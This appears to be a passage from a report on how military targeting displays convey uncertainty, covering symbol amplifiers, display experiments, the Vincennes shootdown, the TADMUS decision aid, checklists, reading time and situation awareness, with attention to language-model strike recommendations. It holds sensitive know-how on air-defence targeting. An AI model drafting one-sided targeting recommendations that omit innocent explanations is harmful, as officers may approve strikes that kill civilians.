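Everything outside a symbol's frame is optional. The Department of Defense calls these additions amplifiers, and one of them is the uncertainty ellipse, which marks the area where an object is most likely to be, given the last report and the sensor's accuracy. The description in the 2014 edition of the department's symbol standard does not specify what probability the ellipse should represent. One system could draw the 50% ellipse for track 7031 and another the 95% ellipse, which is about twice as long. An officer who switched from the first to the second might think the track had become less accurate.

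A track also loses accuracy as it ages. The software can leave an old contact at its last reported position or use dead reckoning, which calculates where the contact would be now if it had kept its course and speed. A dotted line can connect the two positions, a dotted circle can show how far the object could have traveled at top speed, and a label can give the time of the report. Without these additions, a calculated position looks like an observed one, because the standard gives both the status "present".

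Suppose the radar loses 7031 for a minute while the aircraft flies parallel to the corridor, and the tracker's estimate of its speed toward the corridor has a standard deviation of 20 metres per second. Over that minute, the uncertainty in speed adds a position error with a standard deviation of 1.2 km, which raises the standard deviation of the aircraft's distance from the corridor from 1.2 to 1.7 km. The chance that the aircraft is inside rises from 20% to 28%, but the symbol stays 1 km outside.

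The 2014 edition has no amplifier for track quality, a summary of how good a tracker's estimate is. The closest substitute is a two-character rating of a source and its report. B2, for instance, means that the source is usually reliable and the report is probably true. An operator could also type a note of up to 20 characters. For friends and hostiles, a dashed frame can show that someone only suspects the object is at that location, but the standard doesn't use this mark for tracks identified as suspect, because their frame is already dotted.

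Operators can remove further detail from the display. The *Common Navy Warfighting Display Symbology Implementation Guide* (Davidson and Wetzel, 2007) lists text labels, speed lines, dimming and track history among the features an operator can select. The Department of Defense advises using only essential amplifiers to keep the screen clear, and it allows systems to shrink a symbol to a dot. Two officers looking at the same track may therefore see very different amounts of information about how uncertain its position and identity are.

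A map can show age and position error, but often it doesn't. Written recommendations can also leave out doubt, as commanders' staffs did before they had software. *Tactical Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (St. John, Callan and colleagues, 2000) describes how a battle staff digests both certain and uncertain information and then presents one or more courses of action, with the uncertainty "purposefully scrubbed from the picture".

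### Testing graphics against words and tables

Submarines have been a useful setting for testing these displays because passive sonar, which only listens, gives the direction of a noise but not its distance. Officers have to infer the distance from how the direction changes over time, and several answers may fit the same readings.

In *Effects of Graphic and Verbal Probability Information on Command Decision Making* (Kirschenbaum and Arruda, 1994), 16 experienced submarine officers acted as commanders in eight simulated scenarios. Four scenarios described the uncertainty in words and four showed it graphically. The experimenters also varied the ocean noise and how well the system modelled the underwater environment.

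The graphic led to better estimates of range only when the noise was high and the environment was properly modelled. This may be because a quiet ocean leaves little uncertainty to show, and a poor model of the ocean produces a misleading graphic. The officers' confidence did not reliably differ between the two forms, so they did not seem surer when the graphic made them more accurate. Asking officers how confident they are is therefore a poor way to choose between displays, although a study of 16 people could have missed a small difference in confidence.

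St. John and colleagues found a similar advantage for graphics in a memory test. 28 Marine Corps officers and senior non-commissioned officers studied a map of a land battle for five minutes, then drew from memory the enemy's current positions and its positions six hours ahead. The map showed some of them the future positions as dotted arrows and others as outlines ("blobs") around everywhere a unit might be, while a third group read them as text. The rest had to work out the future positions themselves.

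People who had seen arrows or blobs recalled the enemy units' direction of movement better than those who had read text, and arrows also improved recall of the distance. No format improved memory of where the units were at the time or of exactly where they would end up. Only about seven people saw each format, and the experimenters used a lenient statistical test because the study was exploratory. They also measured memory, not decisions. Afterwards, many of the Marines suggested combining the two graphics, with blobs for the possible movements and arrows for the most likely one.

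The text in that test consisted of lines such as "2K SSE or 1K E", meaning that a unit would be two kilometres to the south-south-east or one to the east. A language model's paragraph would be very different. A sentence such as "The unit will probably follow the road to the bridge" might have been easier to remember. The experiment is good evidence for drawing movements on a map, but it provides little evidence about prose that interprets them.

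Twenty years after the first submarine study, Kirschenbaum, Trafton and colleagues measured decisions directly in *Visualizing Uncertainty* (2014). Fifteen officers who taught at the US Navy's submarine school had to manoeuvre a simulated submarine and announce when they knew enough about another vessel to fire a torpedo at it. One scenario showed the possible solutions as lines and areas on spatial displays, and another showed them as a table of numbers. The experimenters then calculated whether the torpedo would have hit.

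The probability of a hit was 0.80 with the spatial displays and 0.62 with the table. Almost all of the gain came from the eight officers who taught subjects such as navigation. The other seven taught the skills that the task required and performed about equally well with either format. With the spatial displays, the first group did nearly as well as the second. Officers also described their own mental work slightly more often with the table (31% of their remarks) than with the spatial displays (27%).

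These figures need some caution because the spatial displays contained more information than the table. One display graded every possible solution, while the table listed only the few most likely. The published hits and misses also add up to 37, although 15 officers with two scenarios each should have produced 30. The result still fits a sensible explanation, that a drawing saves people from turning numbers into a mental picture, a skill experts have already learned.

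Kirschenbaum and colleagues argue more generally that a display of uncertainty should match the question. In an earlier experiment they cite, an animated display of uncertainty helped people predict when a ship would reach a pier, while spatial and numeric displays did not. An ellipse suits the question of whether 7031 is in the corridor, because that question is about place. A drawing has no obvious advantage for showing whether 7031 is hostile, which is not a spatial question.

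### When the doubt is about identity

Graphics have helped less when people had to judge something other than a position. In *Displaying uncertainty*, Bisantz and colleagues (2005) had people make simulated stock purchases. They showed the chance that a stock would be profitable as a blurred and coloured icon, a phrase, a number or a combination of these. The format made little difference to how well people did, but they did better when the scale had more and smaller steps, whatever the format.

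The finding about steps comes from buying stocks, which is very different from air defence, but it applies to any scale. The red frames for suspect and hostile give two steps, while a score gives a hundred, though section 2's example with 100 past contacts shows that many of these may be meaningless. Adding a few levels of confidence to the map might help an officer more than switching between symbols and words.

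Riveiro and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of visualizing uncertainty on decision-making in a target identification scenario*, studied a problem much closer to that of 7031. They had 22 experienced air traffic operators identify and prioritise objects in an air-defence simulation. Half saw only the sensor data. The others also saw lines whose thickness showed the accuracy of the sensor values, semi-transparent circles for uncertain positions, and a track quality value between 0 and 1.

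The operators who saw the uncertainty needed fewer attempts to reach a final identification and reported no heavier workload. But they were no more accurate, and they labelled more objects as suspect or hostile and gave them higher priorities. Riveiro and colleagues suggest that experts assume the worst when safety is at stake. That may be a reasonable habit for someone protecting a ship, but if each additional hostile label makes a strike on an aircraft more likely, showing uncertainty could increase the risk to airliners. The experiment did not find more false alarms, but with 11 people in each group it could easily have missed an increase.

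In the second experiment by St. John and colleagues, 120 Marines read three written battle problems. For each, they chose between two plans for immediate action and a third for waiting for more intelligence. Marines with little command-post experience chose to wait more often as information about the size and make-up of an enemy unit decreased. Those with more experience made about the same choices at every level of uncertainty. The researchers meant all three options to be reasonable, so the result cannot show which group decided better.

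Soldiers became less cautious in a virtual-reality experiment reported in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024). A figure in uniform walked toward each soldier, who had to decide from its camouflage whether it was a friend or an enemy. The figure appeared either in a plain box or in a box with a constantly changing threat estimate above it, shown as a partly filled bar or a row of ten dots. The experimenters analysed results from 29 soldiers.

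The threat estimates did not noticeably reduce errors. When the camouflage was clear and the soldiers had only the plain box, they were careful about calling a figure an enemy, and their "enemy" calls were wrong less often than their "friend" calls. With the bar or the dots, they lost this caution for figures that started farther away. An estimated 18% of "enemy" calls about these figures were wrong with the plain box, compared with 33% with the dots. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the size of the increase is unclear, but the direction is worrying because each of these errors would be an attack on a friend.

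In these studies, people who saw uncertainty shown on a display called more objects hostile, waited longer for intelligence or became less careful about friendly fire. A designer cannot assume that an ellipse, a confidence bar or a warning in a written recommendation will make officers more cautious. Only a test with the officers who will use the software can show how they react.

### Clutter, hard edges and crisp icons

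People usually object to drawing uncertainty on a map because it clutters the screen. Kirschenbaum and colleagues (2014) used submarine scenarios with a single vessel, and they warn that uncertainty ellipses could overlap where many ships sail close to shore. *Visualising Uncertainty for Decision Support* (Chung and Wark, 2016), a review for the Australian defence department, describes an experiment in which people identified targets less well when they saw an uncertainty symbol with a written note of confidence than when they saw the symbol alone.

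The obvious remedy is to draw an ellipse only when an officer selects a contact, or when the ellipse crosses an important boundary, such as the edge of a corridor or a no-strike area. The second rule is safer, because an officer who sees a sharp symbol outside the corridor may have no reason to select it. Asking officers which they prefer is not enough to choose between the rules, since Chung and Wark also found that the displays people like do not always help them decide well.

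Readers may also take the ellipse for a hard boundary. Even when calculated correctly, a 95% ellipse misses one object in 20, so on a map with 40 contacts about two will be outside their ellipses at any moment. In *Graphic Representations of Uncertainty within Sub-Surface Environments*, Brolese (2005) had 24 students track an enemy submarine and decide when to fire. They saw a 50%, 75%, 95% or 99% ellipse, a dot with no ellipse, or a table.

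The display made little difference on most measures. But when the students gave a minimum and maximum range for the submarine, the 95% and 99% ellipses produced the best combination of keeping the limits narrow and containing the true range. Perhaps the students read the limits off the line. If so, they did treat it as a boundary, and the practical answer is to draw an ellipse that nearly always contains the submarine. People would probably read a small ellipse the same way and be wrong more often.

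Crisp icons have the opposite fault, because a sharp red frame shows no boundary at all. The fading symbol for combat identification described in section 2 is one alternative. Holliman, Coltekin and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Entropy and the Visualization of Uncertainty*, tried another on a map of temperature sensors in Newcastle, giving less reliable readings more jagged outlines. Fifteen people searched the map for the uncertain readings and made few mistakes. A jagged frame around 7031 would take up little extra space and warn an officer to look closer. It would not show whether the doubt concerned the aircraft's position, its identity or the age of the track, but a short sentence could.

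## Displays that give orders, displays that give reasons, and checklists

A short sentence beside the symbol for contact 7031 could explain that the doubt is about the aircraft's position, or it could tell the officer to fire. By the early 1990s, researchers had compared status displays, which give the first kind of help, with command displays, which give the second.

In a simulated air-defence task, Crocoll and Coury (1990) showed some people only the software's judgement of whether an aircraft was friendly, some only its recommendation about what to do, and others both. All three groups gained about equally when the software was right. When it was wrong, people who had seen only the recommendation did worse than people who had seen only the judgement.

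Andre and Wickens (1992) also found that people performed better with a status display. According to Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, Andre and Wickens explained that someone who wants to check an order has to work backwards from the action to a reading of the situation that would justify it. An officer who sees "ENGAGE 7031" must mentally list reasons for engaging before passing on the order. With a status display, the officer can reason from the facts to the action.

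A written recommendation supplies that list. The officer can read that 7031 is silent, descending and outside the corridor, and can check each statement, which is a real advantage over an order given without reasons. But the software chose which reasons to include. A map shows 7031's position whether it suggests a bomber or an airliner, while the recommendation in section 1 mentions innocent explanations only to dismiss them. Written reasons make false statements easier to catch, but they don't help much with omissions. An officer could confirm every fact in the recommendation and still not learn that nobody had looked at the civilian flight plans.

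### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and military aircraft. The Airbus climbed normally along its assigned corridor towards Dubai. The cruiser shot it down with missiles seven minutes after take-off, killing all 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) examined the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar's measurements second by second.

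The radar measured the airliner's altitude correctly throughout. But the captain's main view of the battle, a row of four screens each about a metre square, could not show live altitude. The screens showed position, course and speed, and operators could attach a label of up to 24 characters to any track. Live altitude appeared only on a small panel of figures at each console. The captain did not usually consult his own panel because he thought his operators were better trained to read it, and he had set his screen to follow the gunboats.

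The label on the large screen was wrong. An operator had queried the aircraft's transponder with a device that received signals from one fixed area, and he left it set to the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The device picked up a code that American crews associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, probably from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague attached that label to the track. The ship's main system never received the code from the airliner. In three minutes, the crew's radio calls went from addressing an "unidentified Iranian aircraft" to warning an "Iranian F-14".

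The screen also showed the air corridor as a single line, although it was 20 nautical miles wide. Flight 655 was just over 3 nautical miles from the centre, well inside the corridor. The captain had noticed that airliners normally kept to the centre line, so he took the distance as a sign that this aircraft was not an airliner. He might have been less sure if the screen had shown the corridor's edges.

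In the last half minute before the captain decided to fire, another operator began reporting that the aircraft was descending. It was in fact climbing, and had passed 11,000 feet. Both the operator's panel and the one in front of the captain's air-warfare adviser should have shown this, but the adviser passed on the report without looking. Investigators thought the operator might have confused the figures for range and altitude, or might have unconsciously fitted the data to an attack because he was convinced he was watching an F-14.

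The captain received something close to a recommendation with reasons. His crew told him that the aircraft was sending a fighter's code, ignoring warnings, speeding up and descending towards the ship. The reports of the code and the descent were false, and figures that contradicted the descent were available. The investigators thought he might not have fired if the ship's computer system had been his only source of information.

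The *Vincennes* is therefore a strong warning against relying on an unchecked summary, but weaker evidence against prose. People under great stress misread the figures, and a program that took the altitude straight from the radar track could have written "climbing through 12,000 feet" on the large screen. The false F-14 label was on a status display.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and did not answer. Crowe still wanted engineers to look at showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and to separate crucial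 information from the rest. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said changes to the displays would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### The system built in response

The Navy started the research programme Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) because of the *Vincennes* and an opposite mistake a year earlier. In May 1987 the captain of the frigate *Stark* judged that an approaching aircraft was no threat, and the aircraft attacked, killing members of his crew. A display that only made officers slower to fire would make a mistake like the *Stark* captain's more likely.

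Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why the two situations are hard to tell apart. Aircraft above 20,000 feet are generally not a threat and those below 10,000 feet are more likely to be one, but altitude is little help between these heights. Flight 655 was in that range, at 13,500 feet, when the first missile hit it. About a dozen measurements and responses are relevant to a contact's identity and intent, and two or three of them are not enough to establish either.

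Before building anything, the researchers studied the errors crews made. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, counted 148 errors in ten sessions in a simulated combat centre. In about three-quarters of the errors, a team did something late or not at all, such as warning an aircraft or telling a superior about it. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that officers also had trouble remembering what they had seen. Officers confused track numbers such as 7003 and 7033, and they misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, the same mistake that the *Vincennes* crew made.

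The researchers also looked at how officers work out what is going on. In an earlier analysis that Morrison and colleagues cite, 87% of the relevant exchanges of information involved matching events to something familiar. Another 12% involved building a story to explain events that did not fit a known pattern. The prototype therefore gave most of its space to displays that an officer could take in quickly, and had one display for building and testing stories. It had six modules:

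| Module | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Track summary | Labelled figures for one contact, such as course, speed and altitude, with the system's judgement of whether it is a threat |
| Track history | A graph of the contact's altitude and distance from the ship over time, with the reach of its weapons and the ship's |
| Response manager | Bars marking the earliest and latest useful moment for each planned action |
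| Comparison to normal values | Coloured squares showing whether each measurement fits a typical threat or non-threat |
| Priority list and alerts | The most urgent contacts, with the latest alert and next action for each |
| Basis for Assessment | Evidence for and against the system's judgement, along with unknowns and assumptions |

Hutchins and colleagues classify all of these as status displays, though they acknowledge that several contain some commands. The response manager, for example, shows which action to take but also why it is time to take it.

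Basis for Assessment bears most directly on written recommendations. The software starts with a fixed set of possible conclusions, such as "threat" and "non-threat", and constructs an explanation for each. Every explanation has to account for all the data, including data that point the other way, and it does this by adding assumptions. An officer can then compare what each conclusion requires. For contact 7031, an invented version might look like this:

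| | If 7031 is a threat | If 7031 is an airliner |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | No reply to the identification query; descending; probably outside the corridor | Close to the corridor, with a 20% chance of being inside |
| Evidence against | Close to the corridor, with a 20% chance of being inside | No reply to the identification query; probably outside the corridor |
| Unknown | Whether a civilian flight plan matches; whether the pilot would answer a radio warning | Whether a civilian flight plan matches; whether the pilot would answer a radio warning |
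| Assumptions | It carries a weapon; the pilot is choosing not to reply | Its transponder has failed; it has strayed from its route; it is descending to land |

Both columns list the same facts, but facts that support one conclusion count against the other, and each conclusion needs its own assumptions. The written recommendation for 7031 gives only the evidence for a threat and states none of the assumptions. Stating them is useful because an assumption can suggest something to check. Morrison and colleagues point out that if an aircraft is dangerous only when it carries a weapon, the commander can send a friendly aircraft to look.

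Even with the module, the software still influences the reasons, because the module's designers decide in advance which conclusions are possible and which of them each piece of data supports. If 7031 were a weather balloon, neither column would be right, but an officer would be more likely to notice this from a list of strained assumptions than from a confidently worded paragraph.

Rummel (1995), in *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*, asked experienced officers about an early version of a window that listed hypotheses, evidence and the assumptions needed to accept each hypothesis, and some had doubts about it. Rummel grouped the officers by how they would use the system, as "analysts", "validaters" and "reluctant users", and one reluctant user preferred a screen without the window. Officers also wanted access to the raw data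 when deciding whether to engage, and the designers made it available for any contact.

### The test with eight teams

Morrison and colleagues tested the prototype with eight expert teams, focusing on each team's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who together direct the ship's defence. Each team ran two scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The four scenarios simulated peacekeeping missions with many contacts, little time and several aircraft whose intentions were unclear. The experimenters varied the order of the scenarios and gave everyone practice beforehand.

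The researchers asked each team at set times which contacts mattered most, and compared the answers with those of five other experts. Teams with the prototype identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario. There was no difference late in the scenario, perhaps because the critical contacts were obvious by then. Teams with the prototype were also significantly more likely to defend the ship in time against imminent threats.

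The officers spent less time telling one another what the sensors showed. They also asked fewer questions about an aircraft's speed, altitude and electronic signals, all of which the prototype displayed. They asked which actions the team had already taken as often as before, because the version tested did not show this.

The two senior officers were attending to the prototype in 66% of the checks that observers made once a minute. They mostly used the track summary, the track history and the response manager. Officers found the mostly textual modules less easy to use, especially the list of alerts. But they rated Basis for Assessment as a substantial help when the data conflicted and they had time to use it, and rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft.

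These ratings suggest that officers will tolerate text when it helps them with a difficult judgement, if they can read it in time. The ratings don't show that the evidence list prevented any mistaken attacks. Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test the modules separately, and they report no count of friendly or neutral aircraft wrongly engaged. The prototype also added information to the usual displays, so the test cannot show how much of the improvement came from the layout. Eight teams is a small sample, and some of the system's designers also evaluated it.

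The designers then revised the prototype, dropping the coloured squares that compared a contact with normal values, because officers had not liked them or used them as intended. *A benchmark usability study of the tactical decision making under stress* (Schmorrow, 1998) later tested the revised system on basic tasks such as finding a track. The system missed its targets for ease of use and for the share of tasks completed, though all the participants enjoyed using it. Schmorrow asked for ratings of six parts of the screen, but not of Basis for Assessment, so the study does not bear on the case for evidence lists.

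### Blank boxes and missing sentences

Most errors in the early simulations were delays and omissions, so the designers had good reason to include something like a checklist. In the response manager, each bar stands for an action in the ship's standing orders, such as sending a warning or aiming a fire-control radar at the aircraft. A pointer moves along the scale as the aircraft approaches. Hutchins and colleagues describe a design in which colours separate completed actions from those still to do. An officer who has forgotten to send a warning sees an unfinished bar with the pointer nearing the end of the bar.

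A paragraph has no fixed set of parts, so it can look complete even when something is missing. An officer reading the written recommendation for 7031 will notice that it leaves out the flight plans only by remembering that someone should have compared them, and stress makes that kind of memory less reliable. On the checklist in section 1, the same omission shows up as an empty box. This supports the claim that omissions from prose are hard to see, even for an officer who distrusts the software.

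Developers could instruct a language model to mention every required check, whether or not anyone had done it. That would help, but the officer would depend on the model following the instruction every time and would have to search the prose for checks not yet done. A safer option would be to have ordinary software generate the checklist and place it beside the prose, as some designs for evidence tables do.

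A checklist can still mislead, because a tick shows only that someone carried out a check. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* recounts that a sailor on the *Vincennes* looked for the aircraft in the published flight schedule and reported no such flight. The room was dark, the flight was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones. The crew also sent repeated radio warnings. Investigators thought the airliner's pilot, busy with the climb, was probably not listening to the civilian distress frequency, and that the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for.

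A checklist like the one for 7031 would have had ticks in both boxes, and the captain might have taken them as two more reasons to fire. A box with room for the result would have been more useful, because an entry such as "No match, but flights may be running late" would at least have given him a reason to doubt the answer. A short sentence may therefore work best inside the checklist.

Checklists may also lead officers to work through the list instead of thinking about the situation. Hutchins and colleagues call this a "checklist mentality" and say they did not want to take away an officer's initiative. They intended the response manager to work like an assistant that keeps track of what the crew has done and suggests the next step in good time. It also shows the reason for a suggestion. When the pointer reaches the bar for jamming, the officer can see that the aircraft is close enough for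 jamming to work, and can still decide against it.

The test with eight teams gives this answer some indirect support. Teams with the prototype did not warn more aircraft or aim radar at more of them than teams without it, although the rules of engagement called for both. Several experts who reviewed the results argued that a commander might sensibly hold back, because these actions can provoke a pilot who means no harm. Officers who were just clearing a list would probably have done more of both. But officers who overlooked the prompts would have produced the same result, and the experimenters did not test the response manager separately, so they could not tell whether the officers had held back deliberately or missed the prompts.

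## Reading time, glances and situation awareness

An officer can miss a prompt by looking at another part of the screen. Healey and Enns report in *Attention and Visual Memory in Visualization and Computer Graphics* that, at any moment, a person sees fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at arm's length. The eyes make up for this by jumping to a new spot three or four times a second. An officer learns less about contact 7031 in a few seconds if the display requires more of these jumps.

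### What a glance takes in

Psychologists study glances by asking people to find one object among many others. The eyes take about 200 milliseconds to start moving, so people who find the object in less than about 250 milliseconds, however many others there are, have done it in a single glance. People can find a red circle among blue circles this way, or a circle among squares of the same colour. They usually can't find a red circle among red squares and blue circles in a single glance, because they have to combine colour with shape, so they check the objects one after another.

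People also take longer to find a figure when the figures around it vary. In an experiment that Healey and Enns describe, people looked for an L among other figures made of similar lines. Each additional figure added 4.5 milliseconds to the search when the others were alike and 54.5 milliseconds when they varied. At those rates, 50 contacts on a map would add 0.2 seconds if they looked alike and 2.7 seconds if they varied.

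An officer can see a red frame beside the shaded corridor at a glance, and can also get a general impression of the map. People can judge the average size of a group of dots from one glimpse, even though they can't say whether a particular dot was there. An officer might likewise see that the north of the map is mostly red without noticing track 7031. The track number and the score of 0.71 are text, so the officer has to look directly at each one to read it.

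People often have to combine features to identify a military symbol. In *Evaluation of symbol sets for naval tactical displays*, McFadden, Jeon and colleagues (2008) had ten people count the symbols of one kind, such as hostile aircraft, on a screen of 50. People counted significantly faster with colour, but a count still took seconds. Symbols for aircraft and submarines were harder to pick out than those for ships. In pilot tests, people found it almost impossible to tell apart the American symbols for neutral aircraft, ships and submarines at the recommended size, so the researchers left those symbols out. The neutral aircraft symbol would mark an airliner that the crew had correctly identified as neutral.

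McFadden and colleagues also cite a 1991 US Navy evaluation in which evaluators failed to produce clearly visible dashed outlines. The dotted frame that marks a suspect may be just as hard to see.

Colour also dominates shape, in that random differences in colour make a pattern of shapes harder to see, but random differences in shape don't hide a pattern of colours. The most noticeable feature on a targeting map is therefore colour, which shows someone's judgement about identity, while the measurements behind that judgement are in small text. An officer can see in a fraction of a second that 7031 is red, but not why. That speed helps officers find contacts, but it doesn't make a mistaken identification easier to spot.

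### Thirty seconds a paragraph

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the 120-word recommendation for contact 7031 takes about 30 seconds to read, and twenty of the same length take about ten minutes. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so they would need roughly 24 to 41 seconds for one recommendation. An officer who rereads a sentence or compares it with the map will need longer.

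Brysbaert found no evidence that people can choose between several reading speeds, other than by scanning instead of reading. An officer without 30 seconds to spare will probably scan. The first sentence of the recommendation, an instruction to the commander to approve an engagement, takes three seconds to read. For an officer who stops there, the paragraph works like a command display.

The text also goes out of date while the officer reads it. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second covers 6 km in 30 seconds. Its symbol on the map moves, but the paragraph still describes the old position. Software could rewrite the paragraph every few seconds, but then the officer would have to keep starting to read again.

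While reading, the officer is not watching the map and may not notice afterwards what has changed. Healey and Enns describe an experiment in which a researcher altered photographs during viewers' eye movements. Viewers often failed to notice even when the researcher had swapped two people's heads. An officer who was reading could similarly miss a frame turning from yellow to red, unless the software also drew attention to the change.

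### Sharing the work

Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them, according to reporter Katrina Manson's figures, cited by GZERO Media (2026). Spread evenly over 24 hours, that is one target every 86 seconds before language models and one every 17 seconds after. In 17 seconds, an average reader can read 68 words of the recommendation for 7031, which is halfway through the sentence about innocent explanations.

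But these intervals are the time available for each target only if one person handles them all. With more people on duty, each person has longer:

| People on duty at all times | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 5,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 17 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes | 86 seconds |
| 20 | 29 minutes | nearly 6 minutes |

Keeping twenty people on duty round the clock takes sixty people working eight-hour shifts. Reading 5,000 paragraphs once takes about 42 hours, or a full shift for five people reading without a break. Reading time alone therefore doesn't rule out written recommendations, even at the higher rate. In six minutes, an officer could read the paragraph, look for a matching flight plan and call the aircraft on the radio.

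People have less time for each target when targets arrive in bursts. If 100 arrive within ten minutes, twenty people have two minutes for each. A commander who has to approve every strike personally still has only 17 seconds for each, however many analysts there are. But people may not propose strikes on every target the system processes, so the commander may review far fewer than 5,000.

GZERO Media also relays Manson's account of an artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but later found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared. He could see little about why the machine had flagged them. His experience suggests that officers can also rush approvals when the screen gives them almost nothing to read, so cutting the text does not guarantee that they will use the time saved to check the target.

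### Measuring situation awareness

Thirty seconds of reading might still be worthwhile if the officer understood the situation better afterwards. Researchers usually test this with a model of situation awareness by Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people work with machines. Its three levels are perception, comprehension and projection, or anticipating what comes next. Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) explain in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* that an operator goes through these levels repeatedly because each action changes the situation.

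To measure these levels, researchers first interview experts about the decisions an operator makes and the information each decision requires. They turn the answers into questions with known correct answers. During a simulated mission they stop the action at random moments, blank the screens and ask the operator some of the questions. The score is the share of correct answers. A test with contact 7031 might include these:

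| Level | Question during the pause | Where the officer could have found the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Was 7031 climbing or descending? | The map, the checklist or the paragraph |
| Comprehension | Which checks that could show it is an airliner are still missing? | The blank boxes on the checklist |
| Projection | Will it be inside the corridor in two minutes? | The heading line on the map |

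The result could depend on which questions researchers ask. If they asked only about facts in the paragraph, people who had read it would probably do well. For a fair comparison, they would also have to ask about what the paragraph omits, such as the flight plans.

How researchers question operators also matters. In the main alternative to freezing the simulation, the screens stay on and the software tells the operator that a question is waiting. The operator accepts it at a quiet moment, and researchers measure how long a correct answer takes. Green and colleagues report that both methods predict performance about equally well. But freezing the simulation and blanking the screens tests what people remember, which could favour a paragraph that connects the facts in a story, while timing answers with the screens on tests how quickly people can find a fact, which could favour a map. An experiment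 that used both methods would be more convincing than one that used only one.

Researchers can also ask operators to rate their own awareness after a mission. This is much easier to arrange, but Green and colleagues cite a review of many studies, which found that scores on the best-known questionnaire did not predict how well people answered factual questions. An officer's statement that a chatbot gives a clearer picture is therefore poor evidence that it does.

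Good situation awareness makes good decisions more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Even if written recommendations help officers understand a situation, they may not lead to better decisions about strikes, so an experiment has to measure both. In an earlier study by Endsley, operators who monitored a fully automated system understood the situation less well than those who worked with partial automation or none. A language model that interprets the facts for an officer could have the same effect, though following an argument probably takes more thought than watching a machine work.

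### Chat as a competing task

Military staffs used typed chat long before they had language models. American ships relied on it heavily during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and a military spokesman said managing it was sometimes a "nightmare". Cummings observed this problem in a simulator, partly by accident, and described it in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* (2004).

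In the simulation, 42 Navy participants used a map to monitor Tactical Tomahawks, cruise missiles that an operator can redirect in flight. They had to send some of the missiles to new targets when the situation changed. A chat box on a second screen showed status messages and questions from a superior, such as how many targets the missiles had destroyed. Cummings used the time participants took to answer to measure how busy they were, and the accuracy of their answers to measure situation awareness.

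Participants were repeatedly told that redirecting missiles came first and chat last, but many answered all the chat questions before dealing with an urgent redirection. Cummings classed people as "chatty" if they were still answering ten seconds after an alert to redirect a missile. Being chatty correlated negatively (−0.292) with a performance score that combined the speed and accuracy of decisions. It also predicted lower scores in a second analysis that accounted for other features of the experiment.

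A correlation of that size accounts for about 9% of the variation in performance. Cummings called the analysis exploratory because it was not part of the original design. The correlation can't show that chat caused the poor scores, since people who found redirecting missiles difficult may have turned to the easier questions. The published significance level also fits about 80 observations better than 42, so the analysis probably counted each person more than once. The strongest finding is that trained people kept answering messages after repeated instructions to leave them until last.

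The chat box may also have distorted the measurement. Participants' answers were about equally accurate at different levels of workload, and Cummings suggests either that the questions were not sensitive enough or that chat made some people lose track of the situation. Researchers who test a chat interface by asking questions through it could run into the same problem.

Interruptions can also cause people to leave checklists unfinished. Cummings describes a 1987 Northwest flight whose crew received a message from air traffic control halfway through a checklist. They never finished it, tried to take off with the wrong flap setting and crashed, killing 154 passengers and crew.

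Cummings cites experiments on office tasks in which messages disrupted people less if they were relevant to the task, or if the software held them until the person had finished an important step. A language model's answer to an officer's question about 7031 would be relevant, and the officer would choose when to ask. The Tomahawk results apply more directly to a chatbot that sends alerts or recommendations without being asked.

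A language model could even reduce the operator's workload. In the simulation, the superior asked the operator for information the computer already had, such as a missile's time to impact. If the superior could ask the software instead, the operator could keep working on the missiles.

### Hearing the message instead

Designers could have the software speak its recommendation so that the officer can keep watching the map. Hollands, Spivak and Kramkowski (2019), in *Cognitive Load and Situation Awareness for Soldiers*, gave soldiers tactical messages as text or speech, at a fast or slow rate. The researchers scored situation awareness from the soldiers' regular reports to a higher command. They measured mental load with a separate detection task, in which slower responses to signals indicated a heavier load.

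Soldiers who read the messages responded more slowly to the signals and had lower awareness scores than those who heard them. Faster messages also increased the load and lowered awareness, whether the soldiers read or listened.

A follow-up with the same main title, *Cognitive Load and Situation Awareness for Soldiers*, used sounds as the signals to detect. This time spoken messages produced a heavier load than text, presumably because the soldiers had to listen for two things at once. The spoken messages still led to better situation awareness. An officer in a quiet room might benefit from a spoken recommendation, but one already listening to several radio channels might struggle to follow it.

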